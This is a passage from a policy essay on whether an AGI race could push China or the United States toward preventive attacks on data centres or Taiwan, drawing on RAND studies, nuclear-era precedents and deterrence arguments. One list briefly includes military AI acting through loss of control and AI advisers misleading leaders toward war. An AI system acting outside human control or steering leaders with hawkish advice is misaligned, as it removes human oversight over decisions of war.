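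### How long installed chips would last

Deliveries of new chips would stop soon after the plants did, but American data centers would keep running. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post that adds an invasion to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that American companies would gain new computing power at between a twelfth and an eighteenth of the previous rate. It also says the government might respond by giving the leading company its rivals' chips, which would multiply that company's computing power by 2.5.

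The table uses these estimates to show how the effect would build up. It assumes that American computing power would otherwise double every year, that new supply falls to a fifteenth, and that no chips wear out. The country's total computing power and the leading company's both start at 100.

| Time after the cut-off | US total or leading company, no cut-off | US total, cut-off | Leading company, cut-off and rivals' chips |
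|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 119 | 101 | 253 |
| 6 months | 141 | 103 | 257 |
| 1 year | 200 | 107 | 267 |
| 2 years | 400 | 120 | 300 |

After a year, the United States would have little more than half the computing power it had expected. Yet if Washington pooled the country's chips, the leading company would be ahead of its original path for about 18 months. Washington could do this without a war, so the gain isn't a benefit of losing Taiwan. But it means the leading American project could continue through a long interruption by using computing power that would otherwise have gone to other companies and their customers.

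China would also need a long time to catch up. If the United States started with seven times China's computing power, as in *AI 2027*'s figures for August 2027, and Chinese computing power kept doubling every year, China would draw level after about three and a half years. This estimate is optimistic for China, which would lose Taiwanese chips too. According to the essay on war timelines, the United States might keep much of its advantage, because it would have TSMC's Arizona plant and Intel's factories and would stop selling chips to China.

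The length of the shortage is very uncertain. The essay cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to its early-2000s level for perhaps 15 years.

A cut-off therefore works best several years before AGI, when Chinese leaders have the least reason to fear it. In the decision rule, suppose that at this stage they see a 10% chance of subjugation and a 50% chance that a cut-off would prevent it. If they consider a major war four-fifths as bad as subjugation, they would accept only about a 6% risk of war. In the last months before AGI, they might see a 70% chance of subjugation but only a 10% chance that a cut-off would still help. The acceptable risk would then be about 9%, which is still low for a move that could mean fighting the US Navy.

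### Why fear of AGI might still tip the balance

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick make the fullest case that an AI race could change Beijing's thinking about Taiwan. For years, analysts said that a "silicon shield" protected Taiwan because China would not attack an island whose chips it needed. American export controls have weakened that shield by cutting China off from the best Taiwanese chips, while American companies still depend on them as much as before. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable AI lead, they might see a move on Taiwan as a way to both slow the Americans and achieve unification.

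Attacking an American data center would not bring this second benefit. Suppose Beijing values unification at 20, on a scale where subjugation is a loss of 100, and an invasion has an even chance of achieving it. That adds 10 to the expected benefit of attacking. If the chance of subjugation is 30% and the attack has an even chance of preventing it, the expected benefit rises from 15 to 25, and the highest risk of war Beijing would accept rises from about 19% to 31%. At a 25% risk, neither stopping American AI nor gaining Taiwan would justify an invasion alone, but the two together would. The example leaves out sanctions and the losses from a failed landing, which could easily outweigh both benefits.

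An AI race could thus contribute to a decision to invade even if it were only a secondary motive. For the same reason, an invasion wouldn't show how much risk China's leaders would take just to stop American AI.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also think the opportunity is shrinking. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in 2025, but still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins finished chips to memory and other components. They think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. Once it does, attacking Taiwan will do less damage to American AI, so China has a reason to act sooner if it wants to cause such damage.

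In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its total American investment to $265 billion, according to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). If Beijing believes its window to act is closing, this could make it more impatient in the short term, though the announcement alone does not increase chip production.

The argument is weakest on what Chinese leaders believe. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick have good evidence of alarm in Washington and of a chip shortage in China, where DeepSeek delayed a model for lack of computing power. But they acknowledge that China's political system makes its leaders' views on AGI hard to judge, and that it is debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is imminent. They argue only that American progress, export controls and rhetoric could change the leaders' minds.

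They also give reasons for Xi to wait: a fragile economy, corruption in the armed forces, and the forces' lack of combat experience. Beijing may be betting that talk of AGI is exaggerated and that robots and other practical applications will matter more. They say twice that politics, not AI, will remain the main influence on China's decision about Taiwan. They argue that Beijing would have a motive to move if its leaders became convinced about AGI, but they do not estimate how much risk of war those leaders would then accept.

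China also has less dangerous ways to slow American technology. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point to its 2025 export controls on rare earth metals and magnets as a sign that it is more willing to escalate. They could just as well mean that Beijing prefers economic pressure to military force, at least while that pressure works.

### Older motives and Chinese chips

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Sherry Hsiao argues in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that the race has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. The Communist Party wanted unification long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to it. When he met President Trump in May 2026, he called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned of conflict if they mishandled it.

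Hsiao also reports that Chinese regulators are considering barring companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip manufacturers, including TSMC. If Xi wanted Taiwan for its chip plants, it would make little sense to prepare Chinese companies to do without them.

This is good evidence against the seizure story. It is much weaker evidence against a blockade or a missile attack, because China would lose less by shutting TSMC down if it no longer used the company. For now, China still relies on Taiwan for much of its computing power, according to the essay on war timelines. Defense One reports that in July 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. Sales like these help China's AI companies, but they also give Beijing a reason to keep TSMC's plants running.

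New American chip factories weaken Beijing's AI motive for moving on Taiwan in the long run. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. But Hsiao doubts that construction can keep up with AI, given shortages of labor and water, and thinks the new plants may not make much difference before the race reaches a decisive stage. If so, the United States will still depend on Taiwan throughout the period when fear of AGI is most likely to grow.

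The race could also make the United States more willing to defend Taiwan. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argues that a country determined to win the race cannot let its chief rival control the industrial base it depends on. Voice of America reports that in November 2026 Lin called Taiwan indispensable to American hopes of winning a contest for superintelligence. If Washington agrees, Taiwan becomes a more valuable target for China, but also more dangerous to attack.

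A war would also be extremely expensive for China. The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable, AI can make it unstoppable* cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war could cost the world $10 trillion, or about 10% of global GDP in 2024. China's leaders would accept their share of that loss only if they strongly feared American AI or badly wanted Taiwan.

### What intelligence agencies and Taiwan specialists list

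None of the recent assessments discussed here names AGI as a motive for attacking Taiwan. In March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community judged that China's leaders did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. It expected Beijing to decide whether to use force based on factors such as the readiness of its armed forces, Taiwan's actions and politics, and whether the United States would intervene.

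The agencies discuss the AI race elsewhere in the assessment and say that China aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030. They do not connect that aim with an attack on Taiwan, and when discussing Taiwan they mention chips as something a war would disrupt. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, also treated the two subjects separately when she presented the findings to the Senate (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026).

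The agencies come closest to describing a technological motive when they say that China wants to counter what it sees as an American attempt to use Taiwan to undermine its rise. They also write that Beijing could respond with force to critical threats to its core interests. American AGI might count as such a threat if Chinese leaders thought it endangered Party rule, but the agencies do not suggest that they think so.

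Their silence is limited evidence because their list of factors is not exhaustive, and the assessment mainly covers the following year, so it might omit a fear that could emerge later. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) noted that the public version did not explain its judgment on 2027. The National Interest (2026) complained that the agencies hedged on the most likely form of a Taiwan crisis, and The Washington Times (2026) accused them of minimizing the threat from China.

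A Taiwanese security official gave Taipei Times (2026) two reasons why China may have delayed its timetable, both concerning whether it could win. Purges had damaged the armed forces' ability to fight together, and recent wars elsewhere had shown that Chinese weapons performed worse than their reputation suggested.

Specialists who consider an attack much more likely also point to causes other than AI. McKinney and Harris (2024) called an invasion likely within ten years because most of the old deterrents had decayed and Beijing expected less benefit from restraint. They attributed this to developments inside China, Taiwanese politics and worsening relations with the United States. *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, found that 11 of 13 indicators favored action soon. Its abstract lists American commitments, Taiwan's changing identity, China's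 economy and population, and Xi's ambitions, but not AI.

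## RAND's study of preventive war over AGI

The recent assessments of Taiwan do not name AGI as a motive for war. RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) directly examined whether a race to AGI could lead one state to attack another. It treated this as a political question, assuming that rapid progress towards AGI continues and considering what governments would do about it.

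RAND considered three scenarios of how the pressure to attack might play out. It concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a preventive attack is relatively more likely to come from a state that wants to keep its monopoly on AGI than from one trying to stop a rival from gaining one. If the United States leads the race, Washington is therefore the more likely attacker. By contrast, the usual picture, as in Scott Alexander's blog post, is that China does something desperate when it is about to lose.

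Burdette and Demelash posted the working paper on May 2, 2025, and RAND later released a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In the first abstract, they compared the likelihood of preventive "war" in the two situations. They changed this to preventive "attacks" in the revised abstract, but they still call only war improbable in absolute terms. Their finding is therefore compatible with Delaney's 42% for an effective Chinese attack. In the mix used earlier to illustrate his estimate, most such attacks are hacking or covert sabotage, and if that mix is right, the chance of war would be only about 5%.

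### The four variables

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the revised study at length in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). He reports that the study's framework has four variables. The last column of the table matches them to the decision rule, in which an attack makes sense if p × q × D > w × W.

| Variable | More pressure to attack | Less pressure to attack | Decision rule |
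|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in the balance of power | Large, fast and lasting | Small, gradual or temporary | p and D |
| Effectiveness of an attack | A few vulnerable sites | Dispersed, protected and duplicated sites | q |
| Costs of an attack | The conflict will probably stay limited | Heavy retaliation or general war is likely | w and W |
| Perceived inevitability of conflict | The rival will attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | The rival will probably leave others alone | p |

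The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In the earlier invented example of Fearon's commitment problem, a state attacked because its chance of winning a war was about to fall from 50% to 30% in a single year. If the same fall took four years, at five percentage points a year, the state would never have a reason to attack, because the rising state could offer enough each year to make up for the next small loss. Similarly, if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, leaders may feel that they have time to catch up.

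How well an attack would work depends on how AGI is built. If it takes enormous amounts of computing power at a few sites, an attacker has obvious targets, and the study recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centers. Clark presents these measures as a way to make attacks more burdensome for the attacker, but they would mainly make attacks less effective, though an attacker who has to hit twenty sites instead of two also runs a greater risk of war.

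The forum post *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* uses a quantitative model to estimate how far destroying computing power would delay superintelligence. In the model, even extensive attacks on either country delay it by only a handful of years. That is much less than the decades some might hope to gain from mutual sabotage, but it would be enough for a close competitor to overtake the leader if the leader did not retaliate in kind.

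The fourth variable explains why the same technology can alarm one government and not another. Britain tested a nuclear weapon in 1952 and France in 1960. The United States disliked the French program but had no reason to bomb French reactors, because it did not expect France to attack it or dictate terms to it. An American AGI would likewise worry Tokyo much less than Beijing.

### Which beliefs make an attack most likely

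The study finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to get it will keep its lead. In the extreme case, according to a passage Clark quotes, leaders might "roll the iron dice". The phrase recalls the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who spoke of iron dice in August 1914, when many in his government feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight.

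In that passage, leaders have to believe four things at once:

- AGI will shift the balance of power decisively and irreversibly.
- The shift will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction.
- Force can prevent this.
- They can use force without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

Under the last condition, leaders attack because they think they can avoid a general war, so they may be no more willing than others to accept one. A Chinese missile strike in a scenario might therefore reflect Beijing's misjudgment of the American response rather than boldness. Readers could tell which only if the scenario included the chance of war that Chinese leaders expected when they ordered the strike.

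Because of these conditions, a "low" overall probability of attack is weak evidence against a scenario in which leaders already believe in AGI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China's leaders come to hold all of these beliefs, a 15% chance that they attack if they do, and a 1% chance if they do not. The overall chance of an attack is then about 4%. In *AI 2027*, however, both governments already believe by August 2027 that an intelligence explosion has begun. For a reader who accepts that part of the story, the relevant figure is much closer to 15%.

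Clark sees an uncomfortable choice for people who work on AI policy. Officials who understand how powerful AI may become could prepare for it, but they would also have more reason to attack a rival's project. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a preventive war over it but may also underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

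A RAND exercise gives some support to the link between belief in a first-mover advantage and aggression. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) asked participants to recommend how the US government should respond to a Chinese crash program to build AGI. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, quick enough to require bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercise tests the link only on the American side, and a more aggressive response does not necessarily mean an attack.

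### Why the leader may be the likelier attacker

The four variables suggest several reasons a state with AGI might be more tempted to attack than one that fears a rival's AGI.

A country with a monopoly on AGI already has a working system, so it can see what AGI does and knows what it would lose if a rival caught up. A country trying to prevent the monopoly has to act before AGI works, based on a forecast.

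AGI could also give a country new ways to attack. A country with thousands of expert-level AI hackers might disable a rival's data centers without firing a missile, and better defenses might reduce the damage from retaliation. But China would have to attack an American project with the weapons it already has, and American nuclear forces would deter it as they do today.

The leader has less to fear, however, because if China catches up, the United States loses its dominance but is not subjugated. The table uses invented values to show how these differences might offset each other.

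| Attacker and aim | p | q | D | W | Highest acceptable risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, to prevent an American monopoly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 | 80 | 11% |
| United States, to preserve its monopoly with AGI-based weapons and defenses | 0.9 | 0.6 | 40 | 60 | 36% |
| United States, to preserve its monopoly without them | 0.9 | 0.3 | 40 | 80 | 14% |

For the United States, p is the chance that China ends the monopoly if nobody attacks, and D is the harm this would do. In the second row, Washington would accept about three times as much risk as Beijing, although it has much less to lose by waiting. Without the military benefits of AGI, the two countries' figures are almost the same, so with these values the finding depends mainly on how quickly AGI improves the leader's weapons and defenses.

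There are good reasons to expect that improvement to be slow. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the military advantages of reaching AGI first are uncertain and easy to overstate. Enemies adapt, and an army using AGI would still face many of the obstacles that make it difficult to defeat a great power decisively. If so, a country with a new monopoly on AGI might be little more able to stop its rival than it was the year before.

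The United States, for example, held a technological monopoly early in the nuclear age. Prebeck records in *Preventive Attack* that it considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in the years after the Second World War. The Soviet Union had spied on the American bomb program but had not attacked it, so the monopolist came closer to attacking than its rival had, as Burdette and Demelash would expect. But the United States decided against an attack, even though the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. The American stock of bombs was small at first, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe.

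Similarly, only the White House in *AI 2027* asks for plans to strike the other side's data centers. American strikes also appear in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), but as a response to China being close to reaching AGI first. In the RAND study's terms, that would be an attempt to prevent a monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the less likely motive.

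The study's finding could make Beijing more nervous. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to attack Chinese data centers once it had a monopoly on AGI, they would see conflict as harder to avoid and might attack sooner, though they would still have to do so before knowing how powerful American AGI was.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs, which were also expected to give a rival a sudden gain in power. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The first attempt was a failed British commando raid in 1942 on the Norsk Hydro plant in German-occupied Norway. The plant made heavy water, which the Allies believed was the main bottleneck in the German bomb program. They had to attack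 the plant several more times.

Britain and Germany were already at war, so the raids on Norsk Hydro added little risk. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a better parallel for a peacetime strike. The raid destroyed the reactor, but Saddam Hussein then ordered a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the Tuwaitha nuclear site, according to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. By 1987 Iraq had begun work on turning nuclear material into a weapon. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox, in which a strike succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less safe in the long term.

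The same could happen with AI. Suppose an American project needs 12 more months to reach AGI, and a Chinese strike sets it back six months. If the shock leads Washington to add enough money and chips to make the remaining work go one and a half times as fast, that work takes eight months. AGI arrives after 14 months instead of 12, so the attack has delayed it by two months and left China with an enraged and better-funded opponent.

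Targets would also be harder to hit in a later strike. A thesis described in History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* concludes that preventive strikes are useful mainly for buying time and gaining international attention. It adds that Israel's benefit was a one-time gain, because later attackers would have limited intelligence about facilities that were now dispersed and protected. Eisenstadt, of the Washington Institute, expected Iran to rebuild after a strike, probably at small hidden sites or deep underground, and thought more attacks might be needed over the following months and years. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and both were attacking Iran again by the end of February 2026.

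Repeated attacks are much more dangerous against a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. If each attack carried a 10% chance of major war, four would carry a combined chance of about 34%. An attacker might accept the risk of one attack but be unable to justify the risk of the repeated attacks needed to make the delay last.

### Targets that can retaliate

Fuhrmann's count covers only countries without nuclear weapons, so it leaves out attacks on nuclear-armed ones. There have been a few of these. Iraq, for example, fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona nuclear complex in 1991, but it was already under heavy attack from an American-led coalition and had little to lose. No state has used open military force in peacetime to destroy a nuclear-armed great power's most important strategic program.

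The United States twice considered a preventive attack on China. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help limit the Chinese nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike that September, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

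The framework fits this decision well. American officials regarded Communist China as hostile, so the fourth variable favored an attack. But the expected shift was limited, because the United States would still have had a far larger arsenal. American analysts also did not understand the program well enough to be sure an attack would destroy it, and the first Chinese bomb surprised them by using enriched uranium instead of plutonium.

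The second deliberation is a closer parallel to an attack on American AI because China could by then retaliate with nuclear weapons. Prebeck notes that the Soviet Union considered attacking China after border clashes in 1969. Soviet officials sounded out other governments about a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. China was far weaker and had only a small nuclear arsenal, but Moscow did not attack. Historians still disagree about whether it seriously intended to.

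In both cases, the stronger country decided not to attack the weaker one. If China attacked an American AI project, the attacker would be the weaker country, since the United States has several times as many nuclear warheads as China. The consequences for China would therefore be much worse than those that American leaders were unwilling to accept in 1964 or Soviet leaders in 1969.

The expected shift in power could also be much larger. China's first bomb threatened to weaken American influence in Asia, while some Americans expect superintelligence to make every rival defenseless. The 1960s would be a poor guide to a government that shared this expectation, but a good reason to predict restraint from one that expected AGI to bring a large but limited advantage.

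### Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War

In July 2025 Burdette joined Karl Mueller and two other RAND researchers, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, in writing *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Mueller also wrote the essay on averting preventive attacks in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. According to a summary by RAND, the article examines six ways in which AI might contribute to war:

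1. AI gives a state new military or economic advantages, and its leaders see an opportunity for aggression.
2. Leaders fear that a rival will gain such advantages and attack to prevent it.
3. AI reduces the human and material costs of war, so aggression looks easier.
4. AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders turn public frustration against a foreign enemy.
5. Military AI takes an unintended action, through an accident or a loss of control.
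6. AI advisers give leaders wrong or excessively hawkish advice.

The usual scenario of a Chinese attack on American AI belongs under the second heading. An American attack to preserve a monopoly would combine the first three, since AGI would be an advantage worth defending and would also make it easier to defend. A war could also start without any leader having decided to risk one, either by accident or because bad advice persuaded leaders that an attack was safe. Neither kind of war would be evidence of how much risk Beijing would knowingly take.

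The four researchers think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis-management procedures provide further protection.

These reasons come from a world without AGI, and people who expect AGI to change the world completely will find them less reassuring. Hendrycks and Khoja, for example, think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. But until a state has superintelligence, American nuclear weapons would restrain Beijing as much as ever. The historical argument is therefore stronger against a Chinese attack to prevent an American monopoly than against an American attack to preserve one.

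### AGI Rideout

If preventive attacks depend on beliefs about AGI and on the vulnerability of AI projects, governments can try to change both. In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller proposed a strategy for doing so called "AGI Rideout". The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a state with a second-strike capability has less reason to fire early because it can "ride out" an enemy's first strike.

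Their strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would disrupt American progress less. It would also develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, even as those forces changed quickly. They want Washington to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. They do not present the strategy as a plan to win the race or to slow it down.

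Resilience lowers q, as in Mazarr's proposal, while the second part affects the expected shift in power. If the United States could withstand a more advanced opponent's AI-enabled weapons, a Chinese lead would be less frightening and Washington would have less reason to attack Chinese data centers.

This second effect matters more if Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolies. If the United States leads, the likelier target is a Chinese data center, and protecting data centers in Virginia does not make that target safer. China could protect its own data centers. It could also feel less secure if American countermeasures worked well enough to weaken its existing forces, because defenses built to survive an attack could also help the United States launch one.

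### General theory and Chinese decisions

Burdette and Demelash frame their question and findings around "states" and "rivals", and neither abstract mentions China. Much of their framework comes from general research on war, including Fearon's 1995 article and work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on uncertain shifts in power. Debs and Monteiro argue that when a state can clearly see a rival trying to arm, the threat of a preventive attack may be enough to stop the rival. War becomes more likely when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was over Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003.

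Another of their references, Jessica Weeks's 2008 article on autocracies, is more relevant to Beijing. Weeks argues that in many autocracies, other members of the elite can punish a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. This depends on the elite being able to remove the leader, which is less certain in China since Xi Jinping concentrated power. Even if the argument holds for China, it only addresses whether others should believe a Chinese threat, and doesn't show how much risk of war Xi would accept before making one.

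The study uses general theory to argue that war is unlikely and to compare the two motives. Applying these arguments to China requires different kinds of evidence. Outsiders can estimate how effective an attack would be, and some of the losses it would bring, from the location of data centers, the range of missiles and the size of nuclear arsenals. They would also need to know how large a shift in power Chinese leaders expect and whether those leaders believe conflict is inevitable.

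The evidence on those two beliefs points in opposite directions. According to Mazarr, Chinese experts expect gradual competition, which would weaken the motive for an attack. But American intelligence agencies report that China's leaders already suspect Washington of trying to undermine the country's rise. Those leaders may expect a stronger United States to treat them badly even if they don't believe in superintelligence.

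## Would a nuclear-armed China see an American lead as fatal?

Risking a major war over a data center would make sense for China only if it feared something close to subjugation by a stronger United States, not just unfriendly treatment. Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China's leaders will come to expect near-total disempowerment. Yet China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, and nobody has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state. Contributors to the September 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND published with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, disagree about how far AGI could weaken the protection that nuclear weapons provide.

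### Why AGI might not defeat nuclear weapons

Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, argues in his chapter that AGI would give its owner little power to conquer or coerce a nuclear state. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To take that ability away from China, the United States would need either a first strike that disarmed it or a near-perfect defense against nuclear attack, and Fearon thinks neither is likely.

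A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could test, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. China could make the strike harder by adding decoys and moving its launchers at random. A cyberattack on China's command systems might disable its weapons for a while, but the Americans would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

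A perfect defense would be even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy cities or send them into ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of American missile defenses. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could keep some of its own in Lake Qinghai, far inland.

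Some invented numbers show how hard the task is. Suppose China could launch 600 warheads and an American first strike destroyed 98% of them, leaving 12. If American defenses had a 90% chance of stopping each one, there would still be a 72% chance of at least one nuclear explosion in the United States.

Fearon's main example of what a small arsenal can do is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Now it is fairly safe from invasion, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, has not been able to make Kim Jong Un give up his. Fearon notes that North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles, so nuclear weapons are not its only deterrent. But China is far stronger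 by every measure, so his argument should apply to it with more force.

He compares a conventional conflict between great powers to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. China's leaders would presumably care more about staying in power than Americans would about removing them, so they could refuse an American demand to surrender. But the same reasoning makes it dangerous for China to attack first. If Chinese missiles hit Virginia, the Americans would be defending their own territory and would probably accept a very high risk of escalation.

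In the decision rule, Fearon's argument lowers p, the chance that waiting ends in subjugation. The earlier figure of 0.3 assumed, among other things, a two-in-three chance that a decisive advantage is technically possible. If Beijing put that chance at 10%, p would be about 0.04, and the highest risk of war worth accepting would fall from about 19% to 2.5%.

Fearon isn't sure what could be done about an AGI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be far from the most urgent problem. He objects to debates in which one side can assume AGI has any power that physics allows, because no policy could protect against every such power.

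His argument is also more reassuring about the long run than about the transition, because China might need years to adapt its forces to better American sensors and cyberweapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe some desperate measures a threatened nuclear power might take. It could let more commanders launch weapons, build systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps canceling the launch, or threaten to set off a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. A frightened China could therefore respond to an American lead by changing its own arsenal, without attacking a data center, though these measures would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

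### Losses that nuclear weapons would not prevent

Even if nuclear deterrence survives, it only works against threats serious enough to justify nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib note that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect that a United States that lost the AGI race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. If China lost the race instead, it would be safe from invasion but might have to give up its ambitions in the South China Sea and perhaps Taiwan, which would be a severe loss but not a fatal one.

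AGI might also threaten the Communist Party without an invasion. Mueller lists four abilities enthusiasts expect AGI to provide: irresistible military and cyber power, invulnerability to attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. Fearon's case is strongest against the first two. He rightly replies to the third that wealth doesn't let one country conquer a nuclear-armed one. But an enormously richer United States could still decide who gets the best technology and on what terms, and China could hardly threaten nuclear war over its slower growth.

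Beijing could credibly threaten terrible retaliation if American hackers blacked out its cities, but not if they quietly corrupted its weapons designs or leaked senior officials' finances. Fearon himself thinks AGI could greatly help conventional military operations, at least for a time, if one side could disable the other's communications and the other side couldn't do the same.

For China, the most serious gap in the nuclear argument is probably political subversion. Fearon expects AGI to make propaganda more effective, but he thinks it would mainly spread distrust and division, and he dismisses the idea that it could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted. Distrust and division could still be enough to endanger a one-party state, so a Chinese leader could accept everything Fearon writes about submarines and missiles and still fear for the Party's survival. The Soviet Communist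 Party lost power in 1991 while the country had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese party falls to protests and a coup, and its nuclear weapons make no difference.

The table compares these fears, assuming, as before, that an attack has a 50% chance of working and that a major war would mean a loss of 80. The values of p and D are invented.

| What Beijing expects from waiting | p | D | Highest acceptable risk of war |
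|---|---|---|---|
| Subjugation is fairly likely (earlier example) | 0.3 | 100 | 19% |
| Subjugation is very unlikely, as Fearon argues | 0.04 | 100 | 2.5% |
| China will probably lose regional influence | 0.7 | 20 | 9% |
| Subversion might end Party rule | 0.2 | 100 | 12.5% |

A probable but limited loss can justify more risk than an unlikely catastrophe. Even so, these fears might justify covert sabotage, but they would not justify missile strikes unless Beijing were very confident that the United States would not respond with war.

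### Fears that need not be correct

China's leaders would act on what they believed about AGI, whether or not Fearon is right. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the worst outcome a rival might fear, in which the United States uses an AI-enabled advantage to threaten another country's survival. They argue that a government could fear this enough to start a preventive war, even if no such advantage is possible, and might even accept the risk of nuclear escalation. They do not show that any Chinese official thinks this way.

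Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, warns in his chapter of a "preemptive war", in which a state attacks to stop another from achieving or deploying AI that it considers an intolerable future threat. Under stricter definitions, this would be a preventive war. He thinks a government could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even with incomplete information, if it believed that a rival would soon be able to neutralize its nuclear weapons instantly. He considers the usual reasons for expecting restraint weaker than they were in the Cold War. The superpowers had years to develop theories of deterrence, military contacts and ways of building confidence, while AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months.

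Brundage doesn't say that China would be the attacker, or estimate how likely the attack is. He also doesn't explain why a government that feared for its nuclear weapons would attack a data center rather than protect the weapons, as Fearon would expect. His argument about speed partly answers this, because new submarines take years to build, but it is strongest if AI progress is extremely fast and Beijing knows it.

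In another chapter, Kreps draws nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close AGI is, and that a faster, more open race could reduce mistakes. The openness matters because a fast race in secret would leave Chinese leaders with less time and less information.

Mueller's example of a government driven to war by fear is Japan in 1941. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AGI race might feel similarly desperate. But Japan was under an American oil embargo and could watch its reserves shrink each month, whereas China's leaders would be acting on a forecast about a technology that did not yet exist. They would also know that the United States could destroy their cities, which Japan's leaders had no reason to expect when they attacked Pearl Harbor.

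### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three approaches, each of which changes a different part of Beijing's calculation.

**Protect and preempt.** The United States can intercept attacks, hide or harden its AI facilities, and build enough spare capacity to recover. This lowers q, the chance that an attack succeeds. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. It also deters less well when an attack carries little risk of war. With p at 0.3, even a hacking attempt with a 1% chance of success would be worthwhile if the risk of war were below about 0.4%. Mueller includes attacks on the adversary's offensive capabilities in this approach, but warns that they could start the major war that the strategy is meant to prevent.

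The United States can threaten retaliation, which makes attacking less attractive. Damaging Chinese AI in return might not be enough, because a country that is losing the race could gladly sacrifice its own weaker program to destroy the leader's. Threats of greater harm are less credible when the attack is small, and they do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous.

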